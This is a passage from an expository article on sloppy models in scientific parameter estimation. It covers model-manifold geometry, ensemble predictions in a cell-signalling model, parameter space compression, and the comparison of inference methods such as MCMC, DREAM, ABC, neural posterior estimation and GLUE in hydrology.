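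The ribbon shape comes from smoothness. If a curve can't change abruptly, its values at a few times nearly determine its values in between. Transtrum and his co-authors illustrated this with sums of decaying exponentials with positive coefficients. Suppose such a sum starts at 1 and falls to 0.37 at time 1. Its value at time ¼ could be anything from 0.37 to 0.78. If a measurement at time ½ gives 0.49, the middle of the range possible there, the value at time ¼ must lie between 0.56 and 0.65. The extra measurement reduces the width of the range from 0.41 to 0.09, however many exponentials the model contains.

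Each further measurement narrows the remaining range of the model's output. Transtrum and his co-authors argue that it does so by a roughly constant factor, equal to the spacing between data points divided by the time over which the output changes appreciably. When the spacing is short compared with that time, the widths of the manifold shrink geometrically. A parameter added to such a model can change the output only within the small range that remains.

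Quinn and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem in their 2018 paper. They assumed that the output varies with time with a certain degree of smoothness, and showed that all the predictions must then lie inside an ellipsoid whose axes shrink by at least a fixed factor from one to the next. The smoother the output, the faster the axes shrink. They then evaluated three models at 11 points each: a sum of eleven exponentials, a formula for the speed of an enzyme reaction, and a simple epidemic model. The predictions of all three fitted inside the same ellipsoid, with each axis roughly a quarter as long as the one before. The three models have little in common scientifically, which suggests that the ribbon shape comes more from the smoothness of the output than from the biology or physics being modelled.

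The theorem sets an upper limit on the widths, so it explains why most of them must be small but not why they are evenly spaced. It also applies only to models that are fitted by least squares and have smooth enough output. Transtrum and his co-authors expected chaotic models to be exceptions, because a tiny change in a parameter can completely change their output.

Another possible cause is a mixture of fast and slow processes, since slow measurements reveal little about fast reactions. To test this, Gutenkunst and colleagues set every concentration and rate in the growth-factor model to one. The eigenvalues still spread evenly over five powers of ten, so the model was sloppy even without separate time scales, though these can make a model sloppier.

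### Can a change of units remove sloppiness?

Critics objected that eigenvalues depend on how the modeller writes the parameters. Changing the unit of a rate from hertz to kilohertz multiplies the matching row and column of the Fisher information matrix by 1,000, which changes the eigenvalues but not the model's predictions. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) note in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* that a suitable change of parameters can turn the eigenvalues into any positive numbers.

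Taking logarithms solves part of the problem. A change of units only adds a constant to a parameter's logarithm, so it leaves the Hessian unchanged, and replacing a rate by its inverse only reverses its logarithm's sign. But logarithms don't remove the effect of mixing parameters together. In the two-exponential model, we could use the stiff combination as one new parameter and a suitably stretched version of the sloppy combination as the other, which would turn the ellipse into a circle and remove the sloppiness.

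Waterfall and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a polynomial to data between x = 0 and x = 1, with one coefficient for each power of x. The fit is extremely sloppy because neighbouring powers, such as x⁵ and x⁶, have almost the same shape on that interval. But we can write the same polynomial as a sum of Legendre polynomials, which have distinct shapes. Every eigenvalue then equals 1, although the curves and the data have not changed.

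Dufresne and colleagues' point about the choice of distance applies to the usual ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue, which implicitly uses ordinary straight-line distance between parameter sets. The choice still affects practical work. *Using Local Large Language Models to Build Reproducible and Differentiable ODE Parameter Estimation Pipelines* (2025) describes a fitting tool that automatically reports a sloppiness spectrum, and warns that the spectrum depends on the bounds the user sets and on whether each parameter has a linear or logarithmic scale.

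Sethna's group has two replies. The first is that people often care about the original parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues point out that experiments and evolution act on individual reaction rates and binding strengths, not on abstract combinations of them. New coordinates that make the fit look easy don't help a biologist who wants to know one reaction rate.

The second reply uses the widths of the model manifold, which are distances between predictions, so relabelling the parameters doesn't change them. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, measured these widths by following the straightest possible path in each direction from one point on the manifold to an edge. Across very different models, the widths also shrank geometrically over many powers of ten. When the parameters are expressed as logarithms, the square roots of the eigenvalues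 usually give a good estimate of the widths, which supports the earlier surveys.

The width of a parameter's range depends on how we define the parameter. In the logistic example, raising the ceiling K from 10,000 to infinity changes the curve at time 6 by about 0.2%, while the measurement error is 5%. If we used 1/K as the parameter instead, this infinite range would become the interval from 0 to 0.0001. The parameter would look tightly constrained, but the curve would still change by only 0.2%, and it would be no easier to distinguish the ceilings using the data. White and colleagues call a combination of parameters truly unidentifiable when it can vary without limit and hardly affect the model's behaviour.

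The geometric argument shows that in many models only a few parameter combinations matter for the data, whatever coordinates one uses. The eigenvalue range still depends on the coordinates, so it is not a property of the model alone. The argument also requires the manifold to have edges. If a polynomial's coefficients can be arbitrarily large, its manifold has no edges and is infinitely wide in every direction. It takes the shape of a ribbon only if someone limits the coefficients.

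### The same model with different data

Widths and eigenvalues both depend on what the modeller measures and when. Chis and colleagues studied a chain of 14 chemical steps with 16 parameters, using 56 data points in each version of their experiment. The eigenvalues spanned about 20 powers of ten when they measured only the first and last chemicals, but about six when they measured all 14 at fewer times. In a model of ethanol production, 30 well-placed sampling times gave a less sloppy fit than 60 evenly spaced ones.

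Evangelou and colleagues fitted an eleven-parameter model of a power generator to a simulated record from 3 to 5 seconds after a disturbance. The two sloppiest parameters were the rotor's inertia and damping, which was surprising because they govern the machine's most visible motion. Kumar, Parimi and colleagues (2026), in *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy*, showed that the rotor's swing dies out within about a second. By the third second, the rotor is just following slower changes in the magnetic fields, and changes in other parameters can reproduce the faint traces left by the swing. With a record from 0 to 2 seconds instead, inertia became the best-determined parameter.

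Gutenkunst and colleagues had accepted this dependence from the start, writing that experiments designed to measure each parameter separately would naturally not produce a sloppy spectrum. Sloppiness is therefore always a property of a model together with a set of observations.

Sloppiness depends on the ratios between eigenvalues, whereas practical identifiability depends on their size. If every measurement became ten times as precise, every eigenvalue would rise a hundredfold and the uncertainty in every parameter would shrink to a tenth, but the ratios would stay the same. Chis and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical experiment that halves every axis of the ellipsoid. They also found that the least sloppy experiment need not be the most informative. For a network of six genes, the experiments that minimised sloppiness left an average parameter uncertainty of about 23%, while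 another selection had a sloppier spectrum but left an uncertainty of 17%.

A sloppy model can still have well-determined parameters, as the standard model of cosmology does. It has only a handful of parameters, and its eigenvalues are widely spread when cosmologists fit it to the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues note that the measurements are precise enough to determine all the parameters well. Conversely, a model can have a parameter that is impossible to estimate without being sloppy. In a model with one very fast process, this may be true of a single parameter while all the others are easy to estimate, and the eigenvalues then have one large gap instead of an even spread.

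### How universal is it?

The word "universal" in the title of the 2007 survey caused some of the dispute. Physicists use it for a shared pattern with a common cause. Gutenkunst and colleagues said it did not mean that every model must be sloppy, and Waterfall and colleagues had already listed exceptions, including ordinary linear regression, which fits a flat plane to a cloud of points.

Recent papers have found this pattern, but its strength varies. *When many noisy genes optimize information flow* (2025) studied a model of 25 genes that respond to a shared signal, with parameters chosen to maximize the information transmitted. Its eigenvalues covered nearly four powers of ten, and many were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. *Duplication-divergence inspired model for growing scientific collaboration networks* (2026) fitted a model of how scientists come to work together, and its largest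 eigenvalue was only about 100 times its smallest. That ratio is smaller than in the two-exponential example, and the data determined every combination of the model's parameters.

Researchers have also found sloppy spectra in neural networks, which have far more parameters than any cell model. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for the cause in simpler, linear models. It argues that part of the sloppiness comes from the training data, and not only from the network's equations, because real-world data nearly always have a sloppy structure of their own.

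Evangelou and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was still unclear why sloppiness is so common, though geometry offered the best explanations so far. The theorems show why smooth models with many parameters should have thin manifolds, but nobody has a rule that predicts how sloppy a particular simulator will be before its spectrum is calculated. For a modeller who needs a particular quantity, Preston and colleagues recommend calculating the uncertainty of the relevant combination of parameters directly, whether or not the whole model counts as sloppy. That combination can be practically identifiable even when the full set of parameters is not.

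## How can predictions be precise when the parameters are not?

The growth-factor model in which Sethna's group first described sloppiness also made accurate predictions, although its parameters were very poorly known. Brown, Hill and colleagues built it to study PC12 cells, a line of rat tumour cells (*The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks*, 2004). These cells multiply when they receive epidermal growth factor (EGF) and become neuron-like after long exposure to nerve growth factor (NGF). Both factors activate a protein called Erk. The Erk response soon fades with EGF but lasts with NGF, and the researchers wanted to know why.

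Their model has 28 differential equations and 48 rate parameters, almost none of which had been measured precisely. They fitted it to 68 data points from 14 time series, collected in seven experiments at four laboratories. The measurements were in different units, so they also had to fit 11 scaling factors. They sampled more than 15,000 parameter sets instead of keeping just the best fit. Better-fitting sets appeared more often in the sample, and they kept 704 sets that were far enough apart in the sampling to count as independent. Gutenkunst and colleagues later reported that the 95% interval of each of the 48 parameters spanned more than a factor of 50.

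The researchers then ran this ensemble forward to predict experiments not in the data. EGF also activates an enzyme called PI3K, which in the model dampens the Erk response. The ensemble gave a tight prediction that the response to EGF would still fade if PI3K were blocked. This surprised the researchers, who had expected blocking PI3K to make the response last, and so turn EGF into a signal to become nerve-like. When they treated real cells with a drug that blocks PI3K, the response faded as predicted. The agreement was qualitative, since they compared the shape of the response and not exact quantities.

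Two further predictions concerned NGF. Disabling a protein called Ras should weaken the early Erk response, and disabling a related protein, Rap1, should weaken the lasting one. Both agreed with experiments another group had published in 1998. The Rap1 prediction was less secure, because the ensemble's range was clear at one standard deviation but ambiguous at two. Brown and his co-authors called such cases "close calls". A single best-fit parameter set would not have revealed the ambiguity.

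Most of the 48 parameters do affect the fit. The researchers estimated that changing one parameter by a factor of two, while holding the others fixed, would make the fit significantly worse for 37 of them. As with the two decay rates, other parameters can compensate for such a change, and this compensation also keeps the predictions precise.

### Measuring the parameters one at a time

Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how precise the PI3K prediction would be if each reaction rate were measured directly instead of fitted, using hypothetical measurements centred on the best-fit values. Only 24 of the parameters affect this prediction, because the drug shuts down one branch of the network and EGF does not use another. All 24 would have to be known to within about 25% to give a comparably tight prediction, and its range would still be wider than the one from the original fit. They considered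 25% a challenging target for even a single rate inside a living cell.

They then assumed that 23 of the 24 parameters had been measured precisely and that the last, the rate at which one protein (Raf1) activates another (Mek), was known only to within a total range of 1,000. The range of predictions became so wide that they judged it probably useless. About 18 of the 24 parameters would have caused similar trouble if left unmeasured. Yet all 24 were better known in this scenario than after the original fit, which had given a much tighter prediction.

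### The variance of a prediction

A short calculation explains the paradox. Let δ be a small shift of the parameters away from the best fit, measured in logarithms. The cost rises by ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the table of curvatures from the two-exponential example. The likelihood is proportional to e^(−C), so the plausible shifts follow a bell curve with covariance H⁻¹. Let g be the gradient of the prediction, which lists how much the prediction changes per unit change in each log-parameter. A shift δ then changes the prediction by about gᵀδ, and its variance is

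Var ≈ gᵀ H⁻¹ g = Σₖ (g · vₖ)² / λₖ,

where vₖ is the k-th eigenvector, scaled to length one, and λₖ its eigenvalue. A prediction can therefore be precise even when some eigenvalues are tiny, as long as it barely depends on those combinations.

The two-exponential model had eigenvalues of about 0.456 in the stiff direction and 0.0028 in the sloppy direction. If a prediction has a gradient of length one along the stiff direction, its variance is 1/0.456, or about 2.2, in units of the squared measurement error. If the gradient lies along the sloppy direction instead, the variance is about 356. The same fit therefore gives the two predictions standard errors of about 1.5 and 19, a 13-fold difference.

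Now suppose that the measurement error is 0.001 and we want to predict the radiation at time 1.

| Prediction for time 1 | Value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Total radiation | 0.669 | 0.0008 |
| First substance alone | 0.368 | 0.0047 |
| Second substance alone | 0.301 | 0.0051 |
| Total, if errors in a and b were independent | 0.669 | 0.0069 |

The total is about six times more certain than either of its parts. If the fit puts the first rate too high, it puts the second too low, and the two errors nearly cancel in the sum. The fit determines each rate only to within about 1.3 or 1.4%, but separate measurements, whose errors are independent, would have to be accurate to about 0.16% to predict the total equally well.

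The formula assumes that the prediction responds linearly to the parameters and that the cost is exactly quadratic. In *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007) compared the formula with the full ensemble for the activity of Mek after NGF, and the formula greatly overestimated the uncertainty. A measurement of three-quarters activity at eight minutes would have contradicted the model by the ensemble's estimate but not by the formula's. The formula can also underestimate the uncertainty, which may be worse, because a modeller might then reject a model that agrees with the data. These errors come mainly from the sloppy directions, where the curvature is so small that other features of the cost determine how far the parameters can move.

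### When a tight prediction is reliable

A tight prediction is reliable only if four conditions hold, and any of them can fail. The prediction must depend on the parameter combinations that the data have fixed, and the ensemble must preserve the correlations between parameters. The same mechanisms must still control the system's behavior, and any errors in the equations must have little effect on the predicted output.

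Grabowski, Nałęcz-Jawecki and Lipniacki (2023), in *Predictive power of non-identifiable models*, tested the first requirement on a simulated chain of four proteins with nine parameters. They fitted the model only to the activity of the last protein, which left the parameters free to vary by about two orders of magnitude. The model still predicted that protein's response to two new patterns of stimulation, and even its response after they multiplied or divided any one parameter by ten. Predictions for the other three proteins were too vague to be useful. Adding data on the second protein made that protein predictable too.

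But more data didn't always help. When they shortened the stimulus from four hours to one, predictions for the last protein stayed vague even after fitting the model to all four, because the shorter experiment gave too little information about how the system responds over time. Transtrum and colleagues compare a fitted model to interpolation between data points, which works with loose parameters when the prediction lies among things already observed. Similarly, *Classical Mathematical Models for Description and Prediction of Experimental Tumor Growth* found that two models with poorly determined parameters still predicted tumour growth well over a limited time.

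Correlations between parameters are easy to lose when someone summarises a fit. If a table lists a separate range for each parameter, readers may combine values that never occurred together, which is the mistake in the last row of the radiation table. Averaging can also lose the correlations. If the data require the product of two parameters to be 12, then 2 and 6 fit, and so do 6 and 2, but their averages, 4 and 4, give 16. Saska and Nowotny (2016), in *Methods for building accurate models of individual neurons*, describe a finding by Golowasch and colleagues that averaging measurements from several neurons of the same type can produce a model that doesn't behave as any of them should. Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should exchange their data along with their models, because parameter values have little meaning without the data used to fit them.

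A prediction can also fail because a different mechanism takes over, as the ceiling does in the logistic example. According to *A Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Perspective on the Importance of Parameter Identifiability*, blocking a reaction or changing the starting conditions can have the same effect. This did not happen in the PI3K experiment, because the drug removed one branch and the response then depended on reactions that the data had already constrained in combination. If the model includes the new mechanism, the predictions of a properly built ensemble should at least give a warning by spreading out.

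A model with the wrong equations can still give a narrow range of predictions. Grabowski and his co-authors also fitted a simplified model, with two steps instead of four, to data from the four-step chain. The fit was slightly off, and the predictions for a new stimulus were clearly wrong. Yet their range was about as narrow as the correct model's. A narrow range therefore shows only that the data tightly constrain the model's predictions. A more flexible model, with two feedback loops that the true system lacked, predicted as well as the correct one, so the researchers recommend allowing extra possibilities in the model when the structure is uncertain.

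White and colleagues found that determining the parameters more precisely can even make predictions worse. Another team had selected five experiments that should determine all 48 parameters of the growth-factor model to within 10%. White's team simulated these experiments with a more detailed 70-parameter version of the model, which stood in for reality, and fitted the original model to the results. With 7,000 data points, a correct model should have left a total squared error of about 7,000, but the best fits typically left more than 100,000.

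Even after they allowed for this misfit, the parameter uncertainties were below 40%, though some had previously been as large as a factor of a million. But the effective error bars on the predictions now covered almost the whole range of possible outcomes, so the predictions were useless. In the original fit, loosely constrained parameters could compensate for details missing from the model. The new experiments made those details matter, and no single set of values for the 48 parameters could reproduce all the results.

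The same thing happened with real data on gut cells that survive radiation. A six-parameter model of DNA repair fitted the first 19 experiments and explained why a large dose followed by a small one has a different effect from the reverse order. After the researchers fitted it to an expanded set of 35 experiments, it could no longer predict that difference. They suggest choosing experiments that make the prediction of interest more precise, even if the individual parameters remain poorly constrained.

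Successful predictions are also weak evidence that the mechanism is right. When Brown's team removed the PI3K loop from their model, its minimum misfit to the data rose by only about 30% and its predictions hardly changed. *Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that if most parameter combinations in a cell model barely affect its output, reproducing that output does little to show that the reactions behind those parameters occur in the cell. It compares two models of cell division in frog embryos, one with 13 free parameters and the other with three, that produce nearly the same oscillations.

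### Why large-scale laws need few parameters

Physicists rely on a similar insensitivity when they describe a liquid without tracking its molecules. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) shows how this insensitivity arises in a model of particles hopping along a line. At each time step a particle can stay where it is or move up to three sites left or right, and seven parameters set the rates of these moves. After one step, the number of particles at each site measures one parameter. All seven eigenvalues are then equal, so the model is not sloppy.

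After many steps, the particles at each site have arrived by many different routes, and most of the information about individual hops is lost. Machta's team calculated how the eigenvalues change with the number of steps, t. The eigenvalue for the total number of particles grows as t^1.5, and the one for their average drift grows as t^0.5. The eigenvalue for their rate of spread shrinks as t^−0.5, the one for lopsidedness in their distribution shrinks as t^−1.5, and each later one shrinks faster still. The diffusion equation, the standard law for the spread of particles, contains only the first three of these quantities. This gradual reduction to a few important combinations is called parameter space compression.

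Two kinds of particle hop along a line of sites. The first always moves one site, left or right with equal chance. The second stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two sites, left or right with equal chance. After one step they are easy to tell apart, since the first is never at its starting point and the second is there 75% of the time. But neither drifts on average, and both spread at the same rate. After 100 steps, the chance that the particle is back at its starting point is 7.96% for the first kind and 7.99% for the second. Someone who sees only the later positions can't recover the hopping rules, but doesn't need them to predict how the particles will spread.

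The team found the same pattern in a 13-parameter model of a magnet at its critical point, the temperature at which it loses its magnetism. As they observed fewer and fewer of its atoms, the two parameter combinations corresponding to the temperature and the external magnetic field stayed important, while the effects of the others shrank. *Invariance before structure* (2026) offers the same idea as a reason why artificial neural networks with different designs and random starting values can come to represent their inputs in similar ways.

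In both physical models, compression depends on a large gap in scale between the microscopic events and the observations. Machta and colleagues acknowledge that many other fields have no such gap, so models in those fields can't be simplified in the same systematic way even when they are sloppy. White and colleagues point out that without the gap, a detail that a modeller could safely ignore in one experiment may matter in the next.

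Transtrum and colleagues speculatively extend the argument to ecology, cell biology and macroeconomics, where very simple models sometimes capture the behaviour of complicated systems. One alternative they raise is a selection effect, in which scientists choose to study subjects where they can already see simple patterns.

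## How can all the acceptable parameter values be found and weighted?

Brown and his co-authors could make tight predictions about rat cells because their ensemble represented the acceptable parameter sets well. Such an ensemble is hard to build when a model has many parameters, because random draws, as in GLUE, rarely find acceptable sets. With 48 parameters, if acceptable values filled half of each parameter's range independently of the others, only about one draw in 280 trillion would pass. Modellers have developed methods that search more efficiently or need fewer runs. They also disagree about how to weight the acceptable sets, and hydrologists have argued over this since the 2000s.

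### Five ways to search

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk through the space of parameter sets.

1. Start from any parameter set and multiply its prior probability by its likelihood.
2. Propose a random step to a nearby set and do the same there.
3. If the new set has the higher product, move to it. If not, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two products, and otherwise stay put.
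4. Repeat many thousands of times, discard the early part of the walk, and keep the rest as the ensemble.

In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the parameter sets it collects need no further weighting. Sloppiness makes this slow because the steps have to be short enough for the stiff directions, and a random walk needs about n² steps to cover a distance of n step lengths. If the longest axis of the ellipsoid is a thousand times the shortest, crossing it takes about a million steps. A walk can also get stuck near one good fit and never find another.

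*Equifinality of formal (DREAM) and informal (GLUE) Bayesian approaches in hydrologic modeling?* (Vrugt, ter Braak and colleagues, 2008) uses an algorithm, DREAM, that reduces both problems. DREAM runs many walks at once and bases each proposed step on the difference between the positions of other walks, so the steps stretch along the long axes. It stops when the walks give similar results. The study still used two million runs of a river model with five parameters, plus about 60 extra parameters for errors. At one second per run, that would take a single processor 23 days.

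Profile likelihood examines one parameter at a time. The modeller fixes it at a series of values, refits all the others at each one, and records the best fit. If the sum of squares measures the fit, the usual 95% interval contains every value whose sum is within 3.84 of the minimum. Suppose the seven measurements in the logistic example fall exactly on the curve without a ceiling. If we refit the growth rate each time, the interval for the ceiling runs from about 80 to infinity. If we instead hold the growth rate at 0.5, the lower limit rises misleadingly to about 220.

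The method requires one full optimisation for each value tested, with perhaps 20 values for each parameter. If an optimisation stops at a local optimum, the interval will be too narrow. The method gives a range for each parameter rather than a weighted ensemble, although a modeller can profile a prediction in the same way.

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) avoids calculating a likelihood, which helps when a simulator contains so much randomness that nobody can write down the probability of its output. The modeller draws a parameter set from the prior, runs the simulator, and reduces the output to a few summary statistics, such as the average and the spread. If these are within a chosen tolerance of the same statistics for the real data, the modeller adds the parameter set to the ensemble. Most runs are rejected when the tolerance is small, and poorly chosen statistics lose information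 from the data.

Sadegh and Vrugt (2013) demonstrate the second problem in *Bridging the gap between GLUE and formal statistical approaches*. They generated a year of artificial river flow from a model with one parameter, a drainage time set to two days, and then treated that parameter as unknown. When they compared only the average flow, ABC accepted values across much of the allowed range of zero to four days. Also comparing the standard deviation narrowed the accepted range considerably, but it was still wider than the 1.95 to 2.05 days they got from a full likelihood.

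History matching suits simulators that take hours or days per run. It starts with perhaps a few hundred runs, which the modeller uses to train an emulator, a fast statistical approximation that also estimates its own error. For each candidate parameter set, the modeller then calculates an implausibility score,

I = |z − m| / √(V₁ + V₂ + V₃),

where z is the observation, m the emulator's prediction, and the three variances describe errors in the emulator, the measurement and the simulator itself. Sets that score above 3 are usually ruled out. The next wave of runs covers only the remaining region, where a new emulator can be more accurate, and the process continues until further waves remove little.

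Suppose the observation is 10, the emulator predicts 16, and each of the three errors has a standard deviation of 1. The score is 6/√3, or about 3.5, and the parameter set is rejected. If the modeller instead gives the simulator's own error a standard deviation of 2, the score falls to about 2.4 and the set is kept. Which sets remain therefore depends on the modeller's judgement of the simulator's error. An emulator whose error estimate is too small can also permanently rule out good regions. The remaining region has no weights, so obtaining probabilities requires running another method inside it.

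Neural posterior estimation (NPE) trains a neural network to take a data set and return a probability distribution over the parameters that could have produced it. The modeller draws parameter sets from the prior, simulates a data set from each, trains the network on the results, and then gives it the real data. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) explains that relatively few simulations may be enough because neural networks interpolate well. A trained network can also analyse new data sets without more simulations. Its weakness is that it can return a confident answer for data unlike any in its training set.

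### The charge of incoherence

Pietro Mantovan and Ezio Todini argued in 2006 that GLUE is incoherent when it uses informal scores such as the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency. A coherent method gives the same answer whether data arrive all at once or in batches, and it extracts more information from a longer record. In a conference abstract, Martina and Mantovan (2007) repeated the conclusion that GLUE cannot extract information from observations efficiently.

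The five-day flow example shows both problems. Sets A, B and C had squared errors of 2, 4 and 6. Suppose the same flows and errors recur in every later five-day period, and that the formal likelihood assumes independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the weight of set A under each method.

| Length of record | Formal likelihood | GLUE, whole record at once | GLUE, updated every five days |
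|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 67% | 35% | 35% |
| 10 days | 87% | 35% | 37% |
| 50 days | 99.995% | 35% | 52% |

With GLUE, the same 50 days of data can produce different weights depending on how the modeller scores them. The efficiency score is the same for 50 days as for five, so scoring the whole record at once leaves the weights as they were after five days. If the modeller instead multiplies the old weights by new ones every five days, set A ends up with 52% of the weight.

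In *Appraisal of the generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) method*, Stedinger, Vogel and colleagues (2008) tested GLUE on a rainfall-runoff model simple enough to calibrate by linear regression, so the exact uncertainties were known. GLUE agreed with the standard analysis when they used a valid likelihood, but informal scores gave the wrong ranges for both the parameters and future observations. They concluded that GLUE gives "arbitrary results without statistical validity" if the score does not reflect how the errors are distributed. They also pointed out that most GLUE studies give a range only for the model's average prediction, not for future measurements.

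Beven, Smith and Freer (2008) accepted that last point in *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?*, describing formal Bayesian calibration as a special case of GLUE for modellers willing to make very strong assumptions about the errors. They then made fairly small changes to Mantovan and Todini's example so that the assumed errors no longer matched the real ones, and the formal method produced well-defined but incorrect parameter distributions. They argued that in a real catchment, a formal likelihood with a simple error structure may itself be the incoherent choice.

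Their objection applies to the first column of the table. The formal likelihood reaches 99.995% because it counts every day as independent evidence. If a badly placed rain gauge causes the same error in all ten periods, the later periods add little. Statisticians can correct for some of this repetition. Vrugt's team estimated that 76% to 85% of one day's error carried over to the next on the Leaf River in Mississippi. At 80%, five years of daily errors give about as much information about the average error as 200 independent values. But this correction assumes that errors behave the same way throughout the record. Beven, Smith and Wood (2011) argue in *On the colour and spin of epistemic error* that errors due to lack of knowledge change in character over time, so statistical likelihoods greatly overestimate how much information the data contain.

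### More data, the wrong answer

A narrow posterior can be wrong even when the measurement errors are independent. Suppose the logistic quantity has a true growth rate of 0.5 and a ceiling of 100, but the modeller assumes there is no ceiling and estimates only the growth rate. Measurements at times 0 to 6 have errors of about 20%, and the modeller can repeat the whole series. The results below assume a flat prior and noise that happens to average out.

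| Repeats of the series | 95% range for the growth rate | 95% range for the value at time 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.437 to 0.519 | 190 to 510 |
| 10 | 0.465 to 0.491 | 266 to 364 |
| 100 | 0.474 to 0.482 | 296 to 327 |
| True value | 0.5 | 80 |

The range for the growth rate contains the true value with one series but not with ten, and more data only narrow the range around 0.478, the rate at which an exponential best fits the slowing curve. The forecast is wrong in every row and becomes more precise as data are added. The likelihood compares growth rates on the assumption that the exponential equation, with one of those rates, produced the data, so it does not account for the possibility that growth has a ceiling the equation leaves out.

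Even when the model is wrong, the posterior generally settles, as data accumulate, on the parameter values whose predicted distribution is closest to the real one, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* describes the resulting MCMC estimate as wrong but interpretable. It is the best description of the data that the model can give.

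GLUE would not have corrected this forecast either. Its wider range of growth rates might have included 0.5, but an exponential with that rate reaches 403 at time 12, even further from the true value. Spreading the weights more widely helps when the acceptable parameter sets include one that predicts well, but here the modeller needed a different equation.

### The same rivers, both methods

Vrugt's team compared the two approaches on the Leaf River and the French Broad River in North Carolina. They calibrated HYMOD, the five-parameter river model, on five years of daily flow and tested it on later years. For GLUE, they ran 100,000 random parameter sets and kept the best 1%. The table shows how many observed flows fell inside the 95% prediction ranges, and their average width in cubic metres per second.

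| | Leaf River: flows inside | Leaf River: width | French Broad: flows inside | French Broad: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM, calibration years | 94.2% | 18.2 | 94.8% | 15.9 |
| GLUE, calibration years | 76.9% | 20.6 | 88.4% | 17.1 |
| DREAM, later years | 92.2% | 30.3 | 93.2% | 18.4 |
| GLUE, later years | 72.1% | 30.9 | 88.8% | 22.8 |

Vrugt and his co-authors concluded that the methods can give very similar estimates of total uncertainty. That is fair for the widths of the ranges, but GLUE's range for the Leaf River missed 28% of the later flows, when it should have missed about 5%. GLUE badly underestimated three storms in a row because it did not allow for errors in the rainfall data.

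DREAM and GLUE differed in more than their likelihoods. DREAM also estimated a rainfall correction for each of the 57 or 59 storms in the calibration years, and used the spread of those corrections to vary the rainfall in later years. Its ranges included a random term for the remaining error, while GLUE's came from the parameters alone.

The methods differed much more in their parameter estimates. DREAM confined all five parameters to small parts of their allowed ranges, whereas GLUE's accepted values covered almost all of those ranges. Vrugt's team asked whether equifinality might result from a weak method that attributes every error to the parameters. Their results support that explanation for the width of GLUE's ranges, but do not show that DREAM's narrow ranges are correct. On most days, parameter uncertainty contributed only a small part of DREAM's prediction range, so the good coverage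 of that range mainly supports DREAM's description of the errors.

### GLUE as a form of ABC

Nott, Marshall and Brown (2012) showed in *Generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) and approximate Bayesian computation* that GLUE's informal score can serve as the kernel in approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), the function that gives more weight to simulations closer to the data. On this reading, GLUE is an approximate Bayesian method for a model without errors, or an exact one for a slightly altered model, where the threshold for rejecting parameter sets is part of the alteration.

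*Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results* (Wilkinson, 2008) shows that accepting every simulation within a tolerance is exactly right if the real data differ from the simulator's output by an extra error that is equally likely to take any value within the tolerance and never exceeds it. The result also requires summary statistics that keep all the relevant information. A tolerance of 10 cubic metres per second is therefore a claim about how wrong the model can be, which other hydrologists can dispute.

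Sadegh and Vrugt linked ABC to the limits of acceptability. If ABC treats each day's flow as a separate summary statistic and counts how many simulated flows fall inside the limits, it applies the same test as GLUE. The two methods gave nearly the same parameter ranges for a 13-parameter model of the French Broad. But ABC used a more efficient search, which tightens the tolerance in stages and concentrates new draws near earlier successes. It found 1,000 acceptable sets in about 242,000 runs, whereas random sampling would have needed an estimated 6.1 million.

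They also tried a simple formal likelihood that assumed independent errors. Its 95% ranges contained only 17% of the flows in the calibration years and 12% later, compared with 77% and 71% for GLUE and 74% and 70% for ABC. All these ranges reflect only uncertainty about the parameters, so even a correct method's ranges need not contain 95% of the flows.

Scheidegger, Rieckermann and colleagues (2013) expected ABC and the likelihood to agree roughly, and were surprised by the gap between them. In *Interactive comment on "Approximate Bayesian Computation in hydrologic modeling"*, they objected that ABC requires a simulator with random errors, whereas Sadegh and Vrugt had compared the data with output that contained none. They argued that ABC still requires the modeller to state how the errors are distributed, which makes it fundamentally different from GLUE.

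Sadegh and Vrugt conceded in the final version that this broke a basic requirement of ABC. They added random measurement error to the simulated flows and found that the results hardly changed, because the limits were already much wider than that error. The wide limits also help to explain the gap, since their ABC kept any parameter set whose simulated flow was within two measurement errors of the observed flow on about 94% of days, while the likelihood penalised every squared error over five years.

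The link with ABC settles part of the dispute. It gives GLUE a probabilistic meaning if the modeller accepts the error assumptions implied by the score and threshold, and it lets GLUE users borrow faster algorithms. However, it does not determine what they should assume about the errors, which was the main disagreement between Beven and the statisticians.

### Overconfident neural networks

Neural methods can be overconfident even when the simulator is right, because the network only approximates the posterior. *A crisis in simulation-based inference?*, a 2022 paper by Joeri Hermans, Arnaud Delaunoy and colleagues, found overconfident results from every type of algorithm it tested, including some forms of ABC. The paper is a chapter of *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which argues that overconfidence does more harm than excessive caution. A posterior that is too narrow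 may rule out the true parameter value, while one that is too wide keeps some false values. Since no approximation will be perfect, the chapter recommends methods that tend to make the posterior too wide rather than too narrow.

When the simulator is wrong, a neural network may have to extrapolate, because it has learned only from simulated data and there may be no parameter set that produces anything like the real data. In the growth-rate example, MCMC would at least settle on the best exponential. Kelly, Frazier and Warne (2026) identify this extrapolation as one of two causes of unreliable results in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*. The other is that a broad prior generates some extreme simulations, which make it harder for the network to learn the posterior for the real data. They propose giving more weight in training to simulations that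 resemble the real data, and combining this with a form of NPE designed to tolerate a mismatch between the simulator and the data.

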